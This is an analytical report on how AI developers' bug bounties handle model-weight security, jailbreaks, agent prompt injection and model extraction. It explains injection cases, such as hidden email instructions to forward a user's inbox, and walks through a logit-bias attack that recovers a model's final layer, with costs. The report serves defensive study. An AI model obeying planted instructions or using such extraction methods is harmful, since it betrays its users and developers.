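The published examples from OpenAI mostly concern users' accounts. In March 2023, a month before the bounty opened, OpenAI fixed several severe flaws in ChatGPT that could have let attackers take over accounts and read chat histories. According to Paganini, the researcher Gal Nagli reported one of them, a web cache deception flaw. Many websites keep temporary copies of files such as images and style sheets in a cache, so that the main server does not have to resend them each time. In this type of attack, the victim opens a link to a private page, but the link's address resembles that of one of those files. The cache therefore stores the page, and the attacker can retrieve the copy by requesting the same address. If the page contains the token that keeps the victim logged in, the attacker can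 use the account.

Google's researchers publish more, and many of the largest rewards are for flaws in Chrome. Google's highest Chrome reward of 2024 was $100,115, for a way around one of the browser's memory protections (Google, 2025). SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that the company paid $250,000 rewards that year for full escapes from Chrome's sandbox. These flaws threaten the computers of people who browse the web. An attacker could use one against an employee who has access to weights, but the reports are about the browser.

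No published report from any of the three companies' bounties describes access to a system that holds model weights. The closest is brutecat's account of breaking into Google Cloud's production environment. People outside Google have also helped with its internal security without accessing its systems. Google pays for plugins to OSV-SCALIBR, its open-source scanning tool, and says that plugins from outsiders have already helped it find leaked secrets, such as passwords and keys, internally.

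The lack of published reports is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. OpenAI's 2023 rules and Anthropic's current policy both restrict what researchers may publish. A company would also have more reason to keep quiet about a flaw that exposed its weights than about almost any other. Since none of the listed targets clearly holds model weights, researchers who followed the rules also had little chance of finding such a flaw.

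## Jailbreaks, hijacked agents and other model behavior

Many of the problems people find in AI products are in the model's output, such as instructions for making a weapon or a confident falsehood. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ask people to report such output, but their public bounties exclude most of it. Google and OpenAI do pay for reports showing that an attacker can turn a model against its user. Anthropic and OpenAI also run private programs for the most serious jailbreaks, and some of Anthropic's testers have tried to defeat safeguards before the company released them publicly.

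### Why most bad output earns nothing

OpenAI excluded the content of prompts and responses when it opened its bounty in April 2023. It explained through Bugcrowd that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research, SiliconANGLE reported. TechTarget noted an exception for content with a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service in scope. For example, a researcher might be paid for getting ChatGPT to write text that ran as code in another visitor's browser, but would not be paid for getting it to write a virus.

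Google's reason has more to do with how people report the problem. When it opened its AI bounty program in October 2025, it said a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It prefers that people use the feedback buttons inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that the buttons record details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's staff need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model.

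The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which then covered AI products, suggests another reason. It excluded jailbreaks "in your own session". A person who tricks Gemini into writing something offensive on their own screen has not attacked anyone else's account. The rules also excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

Anthropic puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) out of scope in its bounty policy of May 2026, and gives no reason.

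### Whether jailbreaks are different from bugs

OpenAI's argument is mostly right about repairs. If a website doesn't check who is requesting a file, an engineer can add the check, and the same request then fails for everyone. A model's weights contain no equivalent line of code to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse the jailbreak or add a filter that catches it, but a reworded version may still get through. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), one researcher found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked the jailbreak "resolved".

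An open offer could also be expensive. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in August 2024 that all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent", according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*. In a public contest the next month, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, its organizer later told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. A company that paid thousands of dollars for each successful jailbreak would have paid for many reports of a weakness it already knew about.

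The argument is weaker on whether jailbreaks are discrete. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 0DIN, a firm that catalogues jailbreaks, reran known ones against three of Anthropic's models. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. So people can list jailbreaks, retest them and see whether a new model resists them. The drop to 11 may be partly due to less testing, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished, and Hall calls 11 a minimum.

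Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 after a widely shared jailbreak drew the attention of regulators. Few ordinary software bugs lead a company to withdraw its main product. When the model returned in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, much as security teams rate software flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were working on it too. The scale has four components:

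- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attack tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the output into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is automatically level 0.

Anthropic illustrates the first component with Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same model behavior would score zero today because every security scanner now detects the flaw. Rating a jailbreak therefore requires knowing what else attackers can use, which bounty staff rarely need to know when they check whether a website leaks data. The same difficulty came up in June 2026, when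 Anthropic disputed a researcher's public claim about Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had concluded that some of the examples had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

Anthropic's draft also allows reviewers to raise the severity level of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix, whereas OpenAI's 2023 rules excluded jailbreaks partly because they are hard to fix.

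Google's argument seems sound for casual complaints, since a feedback button is quicker than a bounty report and captures the technical details automatically. But a bounty form could also ask for the model version and the full conversation. Google also pays nothing for feedback sent through the button, so a skilled person has little reason to spend weeks on a powerful jailbreak. The exclusions make sense for ordinary bad output but not for jailbreaks that work reliably and help people do something dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to agree, since they pay for some of those jailbreaks privately.

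### Agents that turn on their users

An AI agent is a model that can take actions such as opening web pages, sending email or running code. This exposes its user to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize their inbox when one message contains hidden instructions to forward every email to the attacker. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's instructions in the same stream of text, and it may follow the attacker's instructions.

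Unlike most jailbreaks, an attack that hijacks an AI agent has a victim other than the person typing, and it resembles the flaws that bounties have always covered. Google's "rogue actions" category includes attacks that change a victim's account or data. One example is a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. A second category is for the theft of sensitive data, for example with a prompt that makes the AI summarize someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

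SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that prompt injections are out of scope in Google's AI program, although two of Google's own examples are prompt injections. The most likely explanation is that Google pays based on what an injection does. An injection that makes Gemini write a poem changes only the content of a response, while one that unlocks a door is a rogue action. Under its March 2025 abuse rules, Google similarly accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or property.

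The AI program also covers attacks that make lasting changes to the material an assistant uses for a particular victim, turn on features without permission or put convincing phishing content on Google pages. By October 2025 Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related problems across its bounties, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. If that sum includes the more than $400,000 from the invitation-only Tokyo event that April, nearly all of it went to a few dozen reports. Google said it paid $566,000 for 107 reports at another invitation-only event in Mexico City that autumn, which covered Android and Cloud as well as AI.

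OpenAI's safety bounty covers planted text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI requires the behavior to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. A rule like this is necessary because a model's output is partly random, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. But OpenAI does not say how many attempts a researcher must make, and with few attempts the result depends a good deal on luck. An attack with a 50% success rate has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts.

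The threshold helps staff sort reports, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in five would fail OpenAI's test. If an attacker put it on a web page and ten people's agents read that page, it would have about an 89% chance of hijacking at least one of them, assuming the attempts are independent. Thousands of agents might read a popular page.

OpenAI also accepts reports of agents that take forbidden actions on its website at scale, and of other agent actions if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Tests that involve the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, must follow the terms of whoever runs those tools. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI also used the word "discrete" in 2023 to explain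 why it excluded model behavior, some of which it now accepts.

How OpenAI classifies a report can greatly affect the payment. The safety bounty paid at most $7,500 at launch. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised the rewards in its separate security bounty in November 2026. A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, Codex or the API can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base reward for exceptional findings is still at most $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. If an attacker can hijack an agent by exploiting a missing permission check, a researcher could earn more by reporting the missing check, because OpenAI sends problems that give users access beyond their permissions to the security bounty.

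Anthropic's public policy does not mention prompt injection, and its rules do not clearly cover a hijacked agent. The attack works through the model's responses, which are out of scope, but it may also exploit a flaw in the code around the model, which is in scope. Anthropic still accepts reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, so it evidently counts these as code flaws. But if a user has turned on automatic approval of edits and Claude Code changes a file that other software then runs, Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility.

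Elsewhere, Anthropic does pay outsiders to look for prompt injections. In October 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI in sponsoring $300,000 in prizes for a public contest run by Gray Swan, a security startup that tests models for AI developers. According to Kahn, contestants hid instructions in material that agents would come across during a task, and the agents worked in simulated environments where a successful attack could do no real damage.

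### Private programs for jailbreaks

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers for safety problems in its released models when it expanded the program in August 2024. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered participants early access to a safeguard that Anthropic had not yet deployed and up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks. Participants had to get the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. This requirement dealt with much of the difficulty OpenAI had described, because participants were attacking a fixed target and either reached the threshold or didn't.

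The safeguard used classifiers, separate AI systems that check the conversation and block dangerous content. Anthropic can adjust these without retraining the main model, which makes jailbreak reports easier to act on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the test. Anthropic's researchers invited 405 people from 800 applications, based on their experience, available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous to spread. Language models graded the answers against a rubric, and the reward depended on how many questions a jailbreak got the model to answer.

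None of the participants found a universal jailbreak that got past the classifiers and produced answers to most of the questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That is more than two years of full-time work for one person, but it averages under 12 hours for each person invited. The result is good evidence that the system resisted ordinary skilled attackers, but weaker evidence that it would resist a team that could spend months on the problem.

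Anthropic ran a similar program in May 2025, with rewards of up to $25,000 for defeating a newer version of the classifiers (Anthropic, 2025). When it ended, participants moved to a program on Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic opened on May 22. Later campaigns had top payouts of $25,000 to $35,000, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers counted only queries from participants whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, because others might have been using their access for something besides testing.

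OpenAI has concentrated on biological risks. In its first two campaigns, on the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, researchers had to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten safety questions from a fresh chat. OpenAI scheduled testing on GPT-5 to start on September 16, 2025 (*GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). The GPT-5.5 challenge had only five questions, and researchers could attack the model only through the Codex desktop application (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these campaigns into a standing private program, whose members must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI did not say in that announcement whether anyone had won the earlier rewards, so outsiders cannot tell from it how well the safeguards performed.

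| Private program | What outsiders tested | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | An undeployed safeguard | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Undeployed classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT agent, already deployed | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5, already deployed | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | $25,000, later $50,000 |
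| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later frontier models | $50,000 |

In July 2026, Anthropic launched a separate HackerOne program in which security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. Anthropic did not mention an invitation requirement or any payment in its announcement, so the program may be closer to a disclosure channel than a bounty. Anthropic's public bounty, which is also on HackerOne, still excluded jailbreak reports in May.

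### What the testers can reach

These programs show that AI companies will let vetted strangers test a system before its release. But the access is narrow. In the campaigns that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, participants received API access to the protected model. A tester's prompt travels to a server, where the classifiers check it and the model computes a response, and the tester gets back either text or a refusal. The prompt affects what the model computes, but it does not change the weights or give the tester permission to read the files. A complete success produces a dangerous answer, and the weights stay where they were. (An attacker may be able to work out some of a model's weights from a large number of answers, but that is a different attack from a jailbreak.)

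The same is true of more sensitive tests. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI developers in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes work with models that have no guardrails. Kahn reports that Gray Swan builds simulated environments for all its tests and has people try to escape from them. Trying to escape is closer to infrastructure testing than a jailbreak is, but the environment belongs to Gray Swan, and there is no reason for it to contain a developer's weight files.

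Hijacked agents could be a more direct threat to the weights. AI companies' own employees use agents, and an agent that runs with a researcher's permissions may be able to open whatever the researcher can, including checkpoints. An attacker could then plant instructions in a web page or a piece of shared code instead of sending the researcher a phishing email. The bounties are badly suited to testing this, because an outsider would have to target an employee, and Anthropic and Google limit testers to their own accounts. A tester can show on a test account that an agent is vulnerable, but only the company can check whether the same attack would work on an agent with access to the weights.

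## Extracting a model through its public interface

An attacker can learn something about a model's weights without entering the developer's network, by sending many queries to the model's API and doing algebra on the replies. Of the three companies, only Google lists model theft in its published rules as a flaw eligible for a reward. However, the best-known attack of this kind would probably have earned nothing under those rules, and the category does not authorize anyone to test the machines that store weights.

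### What Google pays for

Google (2023) published the first version of its rule on model extraction on October 26, 2023, in a table of criteria for bugs in AI products. A report qualified only if the attack extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Google's abuse rules still had the same wording in March 2025.

The wording changed when Google opened its separate AI program in October 2025. ZDNET's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes model theft as a security problem that could let attackers steal "complete, confidential model parameters", and gives exposed Google APIs as an example. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) uses almost the same phrase. Neither account mentions architecture, so a researcher who worked out only how a model is built might now earn nothing. But the new rule may require less proof.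 If ZDNET followed Google's wording closely, a researcher has to show only that theft is possible, whereas the 2023 rule described attacks that had extracted something.

Google pays at most $5,000 for a report of model theft, according to *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025). A report of an attack that changes one victim's account or data through a flagship product can earn $20,000. Google's bonus for exceptional reports might raise the $5,000 to $7,500, if it applies to model theft.

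The difference probably comes from how Google classifies the problem. TechRadar reported that Google labels the program's categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6, and the letters presumably stand for security and abuse. Model theft comes fourth in the lists that ZDNET and Infosecurity Magazine published, which would make it A2, an abuse problem. In its March 2025 abuse rules, Google judged impact by privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of users at risk. Stealing a model greatly harms Google and perhaps the public, but not any particular user. The top abuse reward was then $13,337, so the ceiling for model theft may even have fallen.

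Google pays the highest reward that any of its tables allows, so someone who found a way to run code on its servers would earn far more than $5,000. The $5,000 limit matters mainly when an attacker steals the model only by sending it queries, without exploiting an ordinary security flaw.

### How replies reveal weights

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could partly extract commercial models then in use through their public interfaces. Nine of its 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI.

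The attack depends on the last step of a language model's computation. By then the model has reduced the whole prompt to a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector *g*. The number *h* is the model's width. The final layer is a matrix *W* with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, and *h* columns. Multiplying the two gives a score for every token:

*z* = *W g*

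The model then converts these scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Each reply therefore contains 32,000 scores, all computed from only 4,096 hidden numbers. However many prompts an attacker sends, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of *W*.

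A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two shows what an attacker can do with this. Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

| Token | True row of *W* | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
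| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its columns that can be mixed to produce all the others. Here the rank is two, so the attacker knows the model's width is two.

The attacker can also use the first two columns of scores, whose rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), as a substitute for *W*. The values differ from the true weights, but the rows are related to one another in the same way. In both matrices, the row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B, and the row for D is twice the row for A minus the row for B. The substitute equals *W* multiplied by a two-by-two matrix *G*, whose columns are the hidden vectors of the first two prompts, which the attacker does not know.

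More queries don't help to find *G*, because a model with the substitute matrix and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would give exactly the same scores for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues prove the same for real transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Anyone who sees only the scores can recover *W* only up to an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

Real models round their numbers, so no column is exactly a mixture of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much of the data lies along each independent direction, and looked for where these amounts suddenly drop to the level of rounding error. On five of six open models, this gave the true width or one less. On GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model hardly uses the remaining directions.

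### What the attack cost

No commercial API that the researchers knew of handed out the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, which is useful for steering a model toward certain words. Together these features were enough. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token that was already first. All five log probabilities contain the same normalizing term, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one from another. If *y* is a log probability and R is the token that was already first, then for each of the other four tokens

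*z*ᵢ − *z*ᴿ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᴿ − *B*

Each query gives the scores of four tokens relative to R, and the attacker then moves on to another four. To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs the scores of slightly more than 2,048 tokens for slightly more than 2,048 prompts. That is about 4.2 million scores, or just over a million queries. Recovering the whole layer takes several times more queries because it requires scores for every token in the vocabulary.

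| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and did not extract it from the other models in order to protect their weights. After they used the real weights to correct for the unknown transformation, the typical error was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random guess in their tests on open models.

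OpenAI gave permission in advance, and the researchers deleted their data afterward. They chose these five models because they could not get permission for any other production models. So this extraction of weights from commercial models was arranged privately rather than through a bounty, and an OpenAI employee co-wrote the paper.

### Fixes and follow-ups

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A complete fix is awkward because customers use the same features for legitimate purposes. Carlini and colleagues had also worked out versions of the attack for more restricted APIs. The best version that uses only the bias, without any probabilities, takes 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of one, or about 15 times as many.

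More than a year later, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described an OpenAI API that still let users add a bias to tokens and see the log probability of the most likely token. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model just begins to choose it, and the size of that bias gives the token's score. The paper uses these scores to recover hidden prompts, not weights, but the 2024 attack needs the same scores. In 2026, APIs typically returned at most 20 probabilities, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes small changes to the scores that would hide the width. Too much of this noise can make a model less useful.

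The attack recovers only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers, which are nonlinear and can't be recovered with simple matrix algebra. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies whether queries alone are enough to learn an entire model, but for a much simpler family that generalizes hidden Markov models. A survey from November 2026, *From Models to Services* (2026), still cites the 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues for the recovery of exact parameters from production models. These papers don't prove that the deeper layers are safe. Extracting them may have become possible since 2024, and a company that discovered how would have good reason not to disclose it.

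### The attack under the three companies' rules

The 2024 result falls far short of "complete". The last layer of LLaMA 7B contains about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the model. In LLaMA 65B, the share is 0.4%.

The recovered matrix also differs from the real one by an unknown transformation, which for babbage contains about 4.2 million numbers. It may be possible to find the transformation for models that store each weight in only four or eight bits, since very few transformations would turn the recovered matrix into one made up of allowed values. But this type of problem is extremely hard in general, and Carlini and colleagues leave it open.

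Under the 2023 rule, the strongest argument for a reward would have been that the researchers recovered the width exactly, and the width is part of the architecture. But the width is only one number, and Google's rule referred to the exact architecture. Even this argument seems to fail under the 2025 wording. Extracting the last layer of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would cost an estimated $8,000, which is more than Google's base reward for stealing a complete model.

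OpenAI's rules may fit the attack better. Its safety bounty has a category called "OpenAI Proprietary Information", which covers model outputs that return proprietary information related to reasoning, presumably the intermediate steps that a model works through before it answers. The category also covers vulnerabilities that expose any other proprietary information. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* interprets it just as broadly. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the widths of its gpt-3.5-turbo models, so it evidently considers even those numbers confidential, and it would be reasonable to report an API flaw that revealed them.

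Weight files are also proprietary information, but a report that an outsider could open them would probably belong in OpenAI's security bounty, which pays more and covers access beyond a user's permissions. The proprietary information category is therefore most useful for leaks in which the product reveals too much even though no access control has failed.

Anthropic's policy of May 7, 2026 does not mention weights, model theft or extraction. Its exclusion of model behavior is aimed at what a model writes, so an attack that applies algebra to an API's replies might still count as a flaw in Anthropic's code. The research guidelines are a bigger obstacle, because Anthropic tells researchers to avoid tools that generate substantial traffic and not to keep any data they collect. An attack like the one on babbage sends millions of queries and works only if the attacker keeps the replies. Anyone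 wanting to try it on Claude would need to ask Anthropic first, as Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI.

### Distillation

"Model extraction" can also mean distillation, which is training a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model learns to behave like the original but contains none of its weights, and it may have a different width and number of layers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) uses "functionality extraction" for copying behavior and "component extraction" for recovering weights or architecture.

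Google's security analysts use the term "model extraction" for distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google usually shows only in summary. The prompts instructed Gemini to reason in the user's language. The analysts concluded from the range of questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. The analysts attributed attempts of this kind to private companies and researchers around the world. In 2025 they saw no direct attacks on frontier models from the advanced hacking groups they track.

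Google calls distillation without its permission intellectual property theft and a violation of its terms of service. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes the label as "somewhat loaded". The developer does lose something, because a competitor gets part of the benefit of expensive training at a much lower cost. But the competitor doesn't copy any files or break into any systems, and Google Cloud itself sells tools for distillation. The analysts acknowledge that the attackers use legitimate API access, and contrast this with older trade secret thefts, which required breaking into a company's network.

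Under the 2023 bounty rule, a distilled copy was clearly out of scope because it does not reproduce the weights precisely. The exclusion makes sense for the copying itself, since the API has answered questions as designed and there is no flaw to fix, but it makes less sense for a method of collecting a million answers without being noticed. In its March 2025 abuse rules, Google offered rewards for ways to misuse ordinary features at scale, such as posting masses of fake Google Maps reviews without being detected.

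OpenAI comes closer to paying for such a trick. Its safety bounty accepts reports of ways to bypass controls on automated use and evade account bans, and Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* also lists flaws that allow mass account creation. Anyone distilling a model on a large scale would want all of these. OpenAI's proprietary information category also includes hidden reasoning, which the people behind the Gemini campaign were after.

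### A reward without a target

Taken literally, Google's 2023 rule rewarded the extraction of exact and complete weights, which queries to a model cannot deliver. Carlini and colleagues proved that a model's output scores never determine the exact weights of a transformer's last layer, let alone the whole model. Someone who reconstructed every layer up to transformations that don't change the output would have a model equivalent to the original, and Google would surely pay for that report whatever the rule's wording. But the straightforward way to get exact and complete weights is to copy the files, so a reader could naturally conclude that Google wants outsiders to attack the systems that hold them.

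The rest of the rules do not support that conclusion. The AI program's targets are products, and as of February 2025 Google's general rules covered web services and apps, not storage systems or training clusters.

Google's example of exposed APIs suggests that it has in mind cases such as an internal API that is open to the public by mistake and returns parameter files to anyone who asks. Brutecat found an API with debugging functions exposed this way, though it did not return weights. A researcher testing Google's products could come across an API that returns weights without attacking a storage server, and would have a strong claim to a reward under the 2025 wording. A researcher who got only as far as the server behind a product would have to stop there under Google's limits on following a flaw inward. Google's model theft category therefore covers finding that a product exposes the weights,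 but Google does not invite researchers to test the storage or the clusters themselves.

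## Internal systems and the point where a tester must stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their bounties as covering "infrastructure", which could easily mean the systems behind their public products. But neither company's published rules name a training cluster, a checkpoint store, an inference server or an internal network. Google names one internal system, the production environment of Google Cloud, but researchers have to reach it through a product. All three companies want testers to stop soon after proving a flaw, so someone who finds a possible path to the weights cannot follow it to the end.

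### What "infrastructure" covers

In a passage about jailbreaks in its policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic describes the bounty as a search for flaws in "infrastructure and code", then excludes the content of its models' responses. The phrase separates software flaws from bad output, so it is weak evidence about which machines researchers may attack.

The disclosure program that Anthropic closed the same day covered only internet-facing systems, so it excluded internal networks. The bounty policy has no such limit, but Anthropic would probably say so explicitly if it wanted outsiders to test its training clusters. HackerOne's records also have a field for programs with "open scope", which accept reports about anything the company owns. That field is empty for Anthropic's bounty, though perhaps only because nobody filled it in.

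In its March 2025 post, OpenAI used the same word for the bounty's coverage, the internal environments that its contractor SpecterOps attacks, and the data centers it was building. OpenAI mentioned internal environments only in connection with SpecterOps, so the shared word does not mean that the public may test everything it describes.

OpenAI's target list from April 2023 is no more specific. The last group that TechRadar gives is "other OpenAI targets". Naraine's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Ready to Pay Hackers for Security Flaws* says the "Research Org" group covers assets that belong to OpenAI's research organization, but it is unclear whether those include training clusters. The current target lists of OpenAI and Anthropic could still include an internal system that the published rules do not mention.

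Google is more concrete: the March 2025 version of its Cloud rules offers its largest rewards for a breach of the production environment. The servers that run Gemini are presumably production machines, so an attacker who could send them arbitrary commands might be able to extract data from one. But although the attack may end in the production environment, it has to begin in a Cloud product or web service. A researcher who looked for another way in would be outside the program.

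### What Anthropic excludes

Anthropic's policy lists 12 kinds of finding that earn no reward, "subject to Anthropic's discretion", and has separate guidelines for how researchers must behave. Some methods appear in both. A researcher who reports an unrewarded flaw loses only the money, while one who breaks the guidelines may also lose the safe harbor.

**Physical intrusion** earns no reward. The guidelines do not mention buildings, but they require researchers to avoid illegal activities, which rules out break-ins. Anthropic also could not invite anyone into its cloud partners' data centers.

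**Social engineering** is on both lists. Testers may not trick any "employee, contractor, or representative" of Anthropic, by email, phone or any other means. They therefore cannot test whether a researcher with access to checkpoints would give a password to a convincing caller.

**Compromises that involve an insider** earn no reward. Employees with legitimate access may be the most direct route to the weights, since they have already passed most of the controls. But a bounty is a poor way to test for this, because an employee could make money by leaving a vulnerability for a friend to report.

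**Account takeovers** earn no reward either, and the guidelines forbid any attack that would compromise an account other than the researcher's own. This rule protects customers on a public website, but it has a much broader effect inside the company, because every account that can read the weights belongs to an employee or an automated job. If "account" includes the logins that programs use, as it normally does, this rule alone forbids the last step of any route to the weight files.

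**Dependency hijacking** earns no reward, and there is a good practical reason to exclude it. A tester who planted even a harmless package could not choose which of Anthropic's machines would load it, and one of them might be in the middle of a training run. The exclusion also leaves outsiders with no paid way to test this method.

Anthropic also excludes widely publicized zero-days, flaws that become known before the software's maker has a fix, until a patch has been available for 30 days. Under another clause in the same policy, Anthropic decides case by case on public zero-days with a patch less than seven days old. The two clauses are somewhat inconsistent, though Anthropic's general discretion lets it decide either way. The exclusion matters for internal systems because they run a lot of software from other firms, and attackers often use such flaws in the first few days, while companies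 are still installing the patch. It is still reasonable, because Anthropic's staff will already have read about these flaws, and Anthropic would otherwise have to pay dozens of people for reporting them.

### How far a tester may go

Researchers who find an eligible flaw in an eligible product still face limits on what they may do with it. Anthropic tells them not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. They must not access or use data the flaw exposes. They must also avoid the content of anything stored on or passing through Anthropic's systems, unless they come across it inadvertently, and they may not download or keep what they find. Anthropic counts both accessing and destroying data as harm to its systems.

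Other parts of the policy encourage researchers to go further. Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report "unless you need to chain vulnerabilities to demonstrate impact", so it expects some researchers to combine flaws. Its rule on GitHub Actions also favors researchers who can show an effect on a core asset. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to go one step further, despite the rule against going further than necessary. The incentive and the rule are compatible when every step happens in the researcher's own test accounts, but they are much harder to reconcile when the next step is an internal server.

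In April 2023, one of the ten rules of engagement for OpenAI's bug bounty forbade researchers to access, change or use anyone else's data, including OpenAI's confidential data. Programmer DD's summary of the rules is probably complete, since Pringle also reported ten, but it is a condensed repost and the exact wording may differ. OpenAI's new safety bounty followed the same rules as the security bounty, with additions, SecurityWeek reported in March 2026. Researchers in the safety bounty may use only test accounts they own as victim accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

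The table sets these rules beside Anthropic's policy and the 2025 versions of Google's general and Cloud rules.

| Matter | Anthropic, May 2026 | OpenAI, April 2023 | Google, February and March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering premises | No reward | Not in the published accounts | Not allowed |
| Deceiving employees | Not allowed | Out of scope | Phishing not allowed |
| Help from an insider | No reward | Not in the published accounts | Not mentioned |
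| Other people's accounts | Not allowed | Only with OpenAI's explicit permission | Not allowed |
| Leaked credentials | Not named, but testers may not use data that a flaw exposes | Attacks that use them are out of scope | Reports of leaked API keys usually need a realistic attack |
| Outside software packages | No reward for hijacking them | Flaws in dormant open-source projects are out of scope | Separate open-source program |
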